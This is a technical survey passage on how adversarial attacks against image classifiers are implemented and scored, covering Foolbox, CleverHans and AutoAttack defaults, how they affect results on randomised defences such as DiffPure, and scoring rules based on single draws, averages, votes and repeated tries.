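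Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for version 1.8.0, describes a PGD attack that stops early by default and also searches for the smallest budget that works. Its search has roughly this form:

```
low = 0, high = 0.3
repeat 20 times:
    ε = (low + high) / 2
    candidate = PGD(x, y, ε, ε/30, 40, stop_early = true)
    if label(candidate) ≠ y:
        best = candidate
        high = ε
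    else:
        low = ε
return best
```

The user's ε of 0.3 is only a starting value. The search changes ε and the step size together, keeping their ratio at 30 to 1. Halving an interval of 0.3 twenty times leaves a width of about 0.0000003, far smaller than the difference between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

To run a full-budget attack in the usual sense, a user would have had to turn off at least early stopping and the search for the smallest budget that works. If only early stopping were off, the search would still pick a budget that leaves almost no room to go past the boundary. Turning off only the search would leave an attack that stops at the first wrong label, although its steps of 0.01 per pixel could take it up to 0.55 past the boundary on CIFAR-10.

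Foolbox's designers made this choice because they considered the smallest successful perturbation the most comparable measure of robustness. They treated other attacks the same way. In version 1.8.0, the fast gradient sign method tries up to 1,000 perturbation sizes between 0 and 1, increasing the size until the label is wrong. Xie and colleagues ran a version of this attack that used a fixed size for every image.

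According to the 2.3.0 edition of Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the related gradient attack still worked this way in that version. Foolbox 2.4.0 placed it in a module named "v1". In the current version, PGD and the fast gradient sign method both work within a fixed budget, so a paper that reports only "PGD, from Foolbox" could mean either kind of attack.

Even the current default for PGD does not always use the whole budget. It takes 40 steps of ε/30, so no pixel can move more than 1.33ε. If the random start is uniform between −ε and ε and the attack pushes each pixel steadily in one direction, a third of the pixels start too far from the limit to reach it, and the average pixel ends 0.89ε from its original value. With 60 steps, every pixel would reach the limit.

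### What Dziedzic and Krishnan's PGD probably did

Dziedzic and Krishnan report that they mostly used Foolbox's default settings, and their values for PGD (ε of 0.3, a step of 0.01 and 40 iterations) are the defaults in version 1.8.0. They call 0.3 the "initial limit" on the size of the perturbation, a term that fits a search but not a fixed budget. They also describe their attacks as tuned to minimise the distance from the original image.

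They do not give their Foolbox version, so this identification is an inference, but it is hard to believe that the attack used a budget of 0.3. That would let an attacker change each pixel by almost a third of its full range, or up to 16.6 in L2 over a CIFAR-10 image. Small disturbances restored accuracy to about 85%, which would be extraordinary against such a large budget.

The search and early stopping make this recovery much less surprising. If the smallest successful ε for an image is 0.006, each step changes a pixel by 0.0002, or an entire CIFAR-10 image by 0.011 in L2, so the example is at most about 0.011 past the boundary. Uniform noise of up to 0.04 per pixel, which Dziedzic and Krishnan used in another experiment, has a standard deviation of 0.023 in any one direction, about twice that distance. Even with a flat boundary, this noise would restore the correct label on at least 32%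 of draws, and curvature could account for the rest of the recovery.

Their experiment is therefore good evidence that noise undoes minimum-norm examples, but not that it undoes full-budget PGD. The paper also uses the name PGD for a fixed-budget attack. They took PGD code from another group, added EOT, and used it to test networks trained with internal noise, varying either the budget or the number of iterations (up to 1,000).

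### DeepFool's overshoot

DeepFool treats each class boundary near the image as flat, computes the shortest move to the nearest one, and repeats this until the label changes. Each move is calculated to reach an exact tie between two classes, so rounding or a slight curve in the boundary can leave the label unchanged. DeepFool therefore makes the alteration slightly longer, by an amount called the overshoot, to push the image across the boundary.

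Foolbox's default overshoot is 0.02, or 2% of the length of the alteration. If the boundary is 0.5 away, the example ends only 0.01 past it. The overshoot is meant to get a wrong label from the plain classifier, and it gives almost no protection against noise.

A larger overshoot would make DeepFool a simple attack for increasing confidence, but it only scales up the finished perturbation, which Cao and Gong found less effective than raising κ.

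### Why a high margin can end in failure

Carlini's code includes κ in its test of whether an attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack, it adds κ to the correct class's logit, and a wrong class must still have the highest logit. Suppose κ is 40, the wrong class has a logit of 50 and the correct class has 12. The wrong class leads by 38, but adding κ raises the correct class to 52, so the attack fails the test. In a targeted attack, the code subtracts κ from the target's logit instead.

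The code returns the smallest alteration that passes this test. If none passes, it returns an array of zeros, even if it has found images that the network confidently mislabels. Pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, so an array of zeros is a plain grey picture. The network may well mislabel this picture too, and a tester who checks only the label could mistake the failure for a successful attack.

He and colleagues point out that the official code does not output a less confident example even when it finds one. The attack often failed at κ = 40 on their adversarially trained networks, but at κ = 0 it succeeded on every image. The failures therefore show only that the attack did not find an example with a lead of 40, not that the networks resisted it.

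The strict test suits an attacker who needs a particular margin, for instance to fool a second network. It is a poor fit for testing a noise-based defence, because a lead of 38 might be more than enough. He et al. note that intermediate values of κ would succeed more often but produce less robust examples. A tester can run several values of κ and keep the most confident successful example for each image.

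An attack can also fail at a high κ because its search for $c$ ends too early. Carlini's code starts with $c=0.001$ and multiplies it by ten after each failure, so $c$ can reach 100,000 in nine rounds. CleverHans starts at 0.01 and has only five rounds, so $c$ would reach 100 if it grows at the same rate.

### MaxConfidence and attack bundling

CleverHans includes an attack called MaxConfidence, which Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot designed for classifiers that reject inputs with low confidence. It runs a targeted attack for each wrong class within the perturbation budget and keeps the result with the highest probability for a wrong class. With ten classes, this takes nine attacks per image. Unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ, MaxConfidence doesn't require a minimum margin.

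An attacker who uses it does not need to know the classifier's rejection threshold, as long as the threshold is at least one half. Only one class can have a probability above one half, so a wrong class that passes the threshold is also the predicted class. A wrong class can pass a lower threshold without being the predicted class. If the threshold is 35%, for example, a wrong class with a probability of 40% passes but loses to the correct class at 45%.

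Attack bundling runs several attacks on each image and keeps the best result. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues for it because papers often report the error rate for each attack separately and treat the highest as the worst case. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 attacks, and each attack fools the network on a different image. The network's error rate is 1% under each attack, but 100% if the attacker can choose the attack for each image.

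An attacker who bundles several attacks also has to choose how to rank their results. Goodfellow recommends that an attacker who wants the highest error rate stop working on an image once it is misclassified. An attacker facing a confidence threshold should instead concentrate on images that have not yet passed it, and should prefer the more confident of two errors. Bundling for error rate can therefore produce low-confidence errors even if the bundle includes strong attacks.

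Goodfellow demonstrated MaxConfidence and bundling together on an MNIST network, using an L∞ budget of 0.3. One PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.1 and another took 1,000 steps of 0.04. A bundle of these two and random-noise attacks was slightly stronger than the longer PGD attack alone, and adding more random starts made it stronger still.

A randomised classifier makes it harder to choose the best candidate, because an example that works once may fail the next time. Goodfellow suggests classifying each candidate $m$ times and keeping the one with the best average. The winning average tends to be too high. If ten candidates each fool the classifier on half of all draws and the attacker tries each one once, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but it will still work only half the time afterwards. With 100 trials each, the best candidate will appear to succeed about 58% of the time. A tester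 therefore needs fresh draws to measure the final success rate.

### AutoAttack on randomised classifiers

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) and tested it on more than 50 classifiers, including some randomised ones. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with Square Attack and FAB, a minimum-norm attack. Its settings are fixed, so users do not have to tune it for each classifier.

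The two versions of APGD maximise different losses. One uses the cross-entropy, which keeps rising as the error becomes more confident. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$-\frac{Z(x)_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{(1)}-Z(x)_{(3)}}$$

where $Z(x)_{(1)}$ and $Z(x)_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Dividing by their difference makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits. It also means that a higher loss need not bring a larger lead. If the wrong class has a logit of 10, the correct class 4 and a third class 3, the loss is 0.86. It is still 0.86 if the three logits are 1, 0.4 and 0.3, although the wrong class now leads by only 0.6. An attack can therefore use a fixed budget without maximising confidence in the usual sense.

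A copy of AutoAttack's code on Hugging Face lists three versions, "standard", "plus" and "rand". The "rand" version is for randomised classifiers and averages over noise. *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, names this averaging as one of its three techniques, along with combining attacks and using random starting points. In September 2021, the project added automatic checks for classifiers that may not suit the standard version, according to a description of it on Ecosyste.ms.

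According to a change proposed on GitHub in 2024, AutoAttack decides whether an example works from a single evaluation, even when the classifier is random, and does not try later attacks on an image once an example has worked. Averaging the gradient does not fix this. The proposed change would evaluate each example several times and keep the one that fools the classifier most reliably.

A single evaluation can distort the result in both directions. Suppose that, for every image, the first attack finds an example that fools the classifier on 30% of draws, and the second finds one that fools it on 90%. AutoAttack runs the second attack only if the first fails its one check. In these checks, the attacks appear to succeed on 93% of images. If the tester then classifies the saved examples again, only 66% fool the classifier, because AutoAttack kept many of the weaker ones. Trying both attacks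 on every image and keeping the better example would give 90%.

The GitHub user Buntender publishes *AutoAttackFix*, modified code that accompanies a 2025 conference paper by Yiming Liu and colleagues on diffusion purification. Buntender gives the same explanation for AutoAttack's weak performance on randomised classifiers. The problem may also have contributed to the odd result in *DRIFT*, where AutoAttack did less damage than PGD with EOT to a network protected by DiffPure.

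### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations from six libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, none of them randomised, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They mostly kept the other settings at their defaults.

Their score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest successful alterations that any of the attacks found. For each attack, they plot the network's accuracy against the budget and compute the area $A$ under the curve. They then define

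$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

where ρ is the accuracy on clean images, $A^*$ is the area for the best result on every image, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which that best curve reaches zero. With ρ = 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ = 2, $A$ = 0.9 and $A^*$ = 0.6, the score is 75%.

This score rewards minimum-norm attacks. To include fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which each one succeeded, much as early versions of Foolbox did. An attack that always stopped exactly at the nearest boundary would score 100%, even if noise easily undid its adversarial examples. The scores are therefore good evidence of how implementations differ, but not of which attacks best survive noise.

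The table gives average scores for several attacks that differed between libraries. AdvLib is the Adversarial Library, a toolkit partly written by Rony.

| Attack | Dataset | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1 | CIFAR-10 | Original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| APGD, L∞ | CIFAR-10 | Original, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| Elastic-net, L1 | CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 70% | ART, 53.3% |
| DeepFool, L2 | CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 40.6% | ART, 32.3% |
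| APGD, L2 | ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% |
| APGD, L∞ | ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% |

ART's version of APGD scores low in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. Cinà and colleagues attribute the low score to ART's use of five random starts, where the original uses one. The extra starts use up the permitted passes before the search can try smaller budgets. This hurts the attack in their test, but in an ordinary fixed-budget test with enough computing time, extra starts would normally make it stronger.

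They attribute the ImageNet results to the loss function. The original APGD used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. This difference may not fully explain the results, because the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10.

How a library handles batches of images also matters. AdvLib was the only library that let fixed-budget attacks use a different ε for each image in a batch. When Cinà and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images one at a time, Torchattacks' APGD matched the original and AdvLib versions at 98.5% in the L∞ norm.

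Many implementations return the last image they reach, even if an earlier one was better. Cinà and colleagues avoided this by recording every successful image and keeping the one with the smallest alteration. Someone testing a randomised classifier would instead need to keep the image that fools it most often.

Torchattacks' DeepFool could crash on a whole batch because of one image's label, and a minimum-norm attack in Foolbox could stop with an error when limiting the number of altered pixels. The original code for an attack that follows the decision boundary crashed unless every image in the batch started with a wrong label.

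## How the scoring rule changes the apparent success of a randomised defence

An adversarial example fools a randomised classifier only with some probability, so a tester needs a rule for turning these probabilities into a score. Different rules can give the same attack very different scores. For example, an adversarial example exactly on a flat boundary fools the classifier on half of all noise draws, so its success rate is 50% if the attacker gets one try, but 96.9% if the attacker needs at least one success in five independent tries.

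### Four scoring rules

Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier mislabels a given adversarial example on a fresh noise draw. The simplest rule classifies each example once and counts the errors. A second rule classifies each example many times and averages the results, which estimates the mean of $q$ over the test set. A third takes a majority vote over many noisy copies and counts an error if the vote is wrong. The fourth lets the attacker submit each example $k$ times and counts a success if any submission works, which happens with probability

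$$1-(1-q)^k$$

The table applies these rules to two examples from the flat-boundary model, one at the boundary and one that uses the full budget.

| Scoring rule | At the boundary | Full budget |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh draw | 50% | 97.7% |
| Average over draws | 50% | 97.7% |
| Majority vote over 11 draws | 50% | over 99.999% |
| At least one success in five tries | 96.9% | over 99.999% |

The first two rules give the same score on average but differ in precision. If 100 examples each succeed half the time, the score has a standard error of 5 percentage points with one draw per example and 0.7 percentage points with 50 draws per example.

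An average success rate can also hide how often an attacker would succeed if allowed several tries. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) counts how often each adversarial example evades the same defence in 100 tries, then averages the counts. For one defence on one dataset, the average was 53.9%. An average near 50% could mean that every example works half the time, or that half the examples always work and the rest never do. Five tries would raise the success rate to 96.9% in the first case but leave it at 50% in the second, so a tester should report the probabilities for individual examples as well as their average.

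### The same examples under two rules

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked DiffPure and two similar defences, one that uses a different kind of diffusion model and one that uses an energy-based model to move the image towards more typical ones. They saved the adversarial examples and scored them in two ways. The table gives accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images when each image is purified once and when the outputs from 50 purifications are combined, which works much like a vote.

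| Defence | Budget | One purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | L∞, 8/255 | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | L2, 0.5 | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Discrete diffusion | L∞, 8/255 | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Discrete diffusion | L2, 0.5 | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| Energy-based model | L∞, 8/255 | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Energy-based model | L2, 0.5 | 42.0% | 41.8% |

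Combining 50 purifications helped the attacker at the L∞ budget, which allows alterations of up to 1.74 in L2, but helped both diffusion defences at the much smaller L2 budget. This would be expected if most successful examples at the larger budget are well past the boundary, while many at the smaller budget fool the classifier on only a minority of draws. Combining purifications also raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from about 89% to 93%, so some of DiffPure's gain at the L2 budget may be unrelated to the attack.

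Du and colleagues also rescored an earlier attack, DiffAttack. Its designers reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%, but rescoring gave 55.5% with one purification and 61.6% with 50. The original and repeated tests probably used different images, which may explain part of the gap. Du and colleagues warn that counting an attack as successful once an altered image fools a single draw can make it look stronger than it is. Such an attack gets a new try at every step, as early-stopped PGD does, so its reported success is closer to success under the fourth rule than under the first.

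### Attackers who try again

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one error. The attacker does not have to know anything about the network. If the classifier draws new noise for each try and is right with probability $p$ each time, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. If the defender instead chooses the noise once and reuses it, every try gives the same answer, and the probability that this answer is correct stays at $p$, averaged over the possible choices of noise.

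Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. They compared votes that used fresh noise each time with votes that always used the same noise. As the number of tries grew, accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with fixed noise, even when each vote used 100 copies.

That experiment used ordinary test images with no adversarial changes, so repetition alone can produce errors. A tester who uses the fourth rule should therefore apply it to clean images too. In the flat-boundary model, the classifier mislabels the clean image on 2.3% of draws. An attacker who submits it unaltered has an 11% chance of at least one error in five tries, 50% in 30 and 90% in 100. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids a similar problem by using the same noise vectors for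 every attack on an image, so that accuracy does not fall merely because extra attacks add chances of an unlucky draw.

Voting makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed if the example has not reached the boundary. In the flat-boundary model, an alteration of 0.4 fools the classifier on 34.5% of draws and has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. That chance falls to 53% if each answer is a vote over 11 draws. Voting does not help at the boundary, where the chance remains 96.9%.

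Fixing the noise prevents repeated tries from helping, but Lucas and colleagues point out that it also removes the mathematical guarantee of randomised smoothing, because an attacker who knows the noise can optimise against those particular draws. The boundary then stops moving, so an example that only just crosses it works every time. The defender could try to keep the noise secret, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, require that an attacker cannot work out the secret by querying the system. Their standard allows fresh noise drawn from a known distribution, but not a single random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtraction.

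Lucas and colleagues found that attacks on randomised smoothing did about equally well with fixed and fresh noise once each vote used at least five copies. DiffPure's accuracy under attack, by contrast, was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the purification itself. The large jump from one pattern to two may also reflect a weak attack, since an attacker could average the gradients over both patterns exactly, as with the four filters in *DRIFT*.

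### Which rule suits which use

The first rule is appropriate when an attacker has only one try, for instance because a failed try leads to a permanent block. A confident attack matters most in this case. Using the full budget instead of stopping at the boundary raises the success rate by 48 percentage points with one try, but by only 3 points with five.

Sharad and colleagues build the one-try rule into a formal game. The attacker may query the classifier freely while preparing an example but can submit only one example for each original image, which prevents the attacker from scoring extra successes with near-copies. They add that the usual idea of a fixed set of adversarial examples makes no sense for a randomised classifier, because the same image can belong to the set on one draw and not on the next.

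The average is the right measure of expected damage when an attacker sends one altered image to many separate systems. If the image works half the time, about 500 of 1,000 systems will mislabel it. The average is also the best of the four scoring rules for comparing attacks, because it has the same expected value as the one-draw score but less random error. The voting rule is appropriate only if the deployed system also takes a vote among the same number of copies.

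The fourth rule suits services that let users easily make repeated attempts, such as an upload filter that allows another try after a rejection. Two studies of diffusion purification argue that testers have neglected the risk from repeated attempts. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) finds that classifying each example only once underestimates this risk, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that the defence's robustness collapses when the test allows for randomness and resubmission. The result depends heavily on $k$, so a tester should base $k$ on the number of attempts the real system allows.

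### The smallest successful alteration

Each noise draw moves a randomised classifier's boundary, so the smallest successful alteration varies in size from draw to draw. In the flat-boundary model, its size averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and on 2.3% of draws the clean image is already on the wrong side of the boundary.

An attacker who keeps the smallest alteration that worked will therefore report smaller values after a longer search. The median size is 0.5 with one draw and about 0.13 with ten. With 100 draws, there is a 90% chance that no alteration is needed. These values come from the luckiest draw and are a poor guide to how well the alteration will work next time.

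The remedy is to fix the required probability of success, $q$, and define the smallest alteration as

$$\varepsilon_q(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(f(x+\delta+\eta)\neq y\big)\ge q$$

This definition does not depend on how long the attacker searches, although a poor search may still miss the minimum. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses a similar requirement: it counts an adversarial input only if the input fools at least a fixed share of several randomised installations of a defence.

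The table uses the same idea to compare the distortion needed under each scoring rule for a 90% chance of success in the flat-boundary model.

| Scoring rule | Alteration needed |
|---|---|
| One fresh draw | 0.82 |
| Majority vote over 11 draws | 0.62 |
| At least one success in 5 tries | 0.42 |
| At least one success in 20 tries | 0.19 |
| At least one success in 100 tries | none |

With five tries, the attacker does not even need to reach the plain classifier's boundary, which is 0.5 away.

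### The case for whole curves

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to plot accuracy against the perturbation budget and to extend the curve until every attack succeeds. An attack with no limit on distortion can replace the image with one from another class, so if it still fails, the attack is faulty. Minimum-norm attacks produce the curve with little computation, since one run gives every point on it.

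*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single point on the curve can mislead because an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another. Papers that report success at a fixed budget are also hard to compare with papers that report a median distortion. Cinà and colleagues prefer the area under the curve, but note that it also depends on accuracy before the attack, which AttackBench's optimality score takes into account.

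Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the choice of budget can change how defences rank. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks and ten ImageNet networks with AutoAttack at a range of budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking under the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under L∞.

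Their alternative combines several minimum-norm attacks, which share a fixed number of passes through the network. They chose the combination on 17 networks and tested it on the other 13. With 12,000 passes per image, its curves were at least as close to the best known results as AutoAttack's on all 13 networks under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞. At AutoAttack's standard budgets, it did at least as well on 10 networks under L1, 13 under L2 and 5 under L∞. Its advantage is therefore clear for whole curves but not for the standard L∞ test, where AutoAttack left slightly lower accuracy on average.

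To rank the defences, Scionis and colleagues construct an ideal defence that resists the attack on each image as well as the best real defence does on that image. A defence's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal curve. This score doesn't require choosing a budget, but the choice of norm still affects the ranking. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under L∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms.

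### How far the case carries over

Minimum-norm evaluation is well suited to a deterministic classifier, because a barely wrong label counts as much as a confidently wrong one. It also applies directly to a randomised defence that fixes its noise, and approximately to one that votes over so many copies that its answers hardly vary.

For a classifier that uses one fresh draw, the list must contain $\varepsilon_q$ for a stated $q$. The share of images with $\varepsilon_q$ above a given budget then serves as robust accuracy at that budget. Each choice of $q$ gives a different curve, and the choice can change which defence looks better. For example, one flat-boundary defence might have its boundary 0.5 away and σ = 0.25, and another might have its boundary 0.45 away and σ = 0.5. The first requires the larger alteration at $q$ = 50% (0.5 versus 0.45), but the second does at $q$ = 90% (1.09 versus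 0.82).

Most existing minimum-norm attacks accept an alteration after a single wrong label, so they need changes before they can compute these curves. In the flat-boundary model, a binary search over sizes from 0 to 1, with one draw at each size, has about an 8% chance of ending at 0.25 or below, where an alteration fools the classifier on at most 16% of draws. The search should instead classify each candidate many times. Even with 100 draws, the standard error is 3 percentage points when the true success rate is 90%.

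Randomness also makes a shortcut in *Adversarial Frontiers* unreliable. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, a tester can reject the new one without searching further, because more searching can only lower its curve. With a randomised classifier, more searching can lower the curve through luck alone, so the shortcut is safe only if the tester checks the success probability of every alteration. Scionis and colleagues warn that their attacks, which rely on gradients, do not reliably test defences that obscure gradients.

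Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a deterministic version of every randomised defence. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the noise first, confirming that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restoring the randomness. A deterministic version also allows a brute-force check that would need many draws at every point on a randomised classifier. In this check, Lucas and colleagues classify a grid of points in a space of one to six dimensions around each image. On a deterministic defence already known to obscure its gradients, the grid search found errors for 95% of the images on which any method could find one, while a single run of PGD in the same space found errors for 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%.
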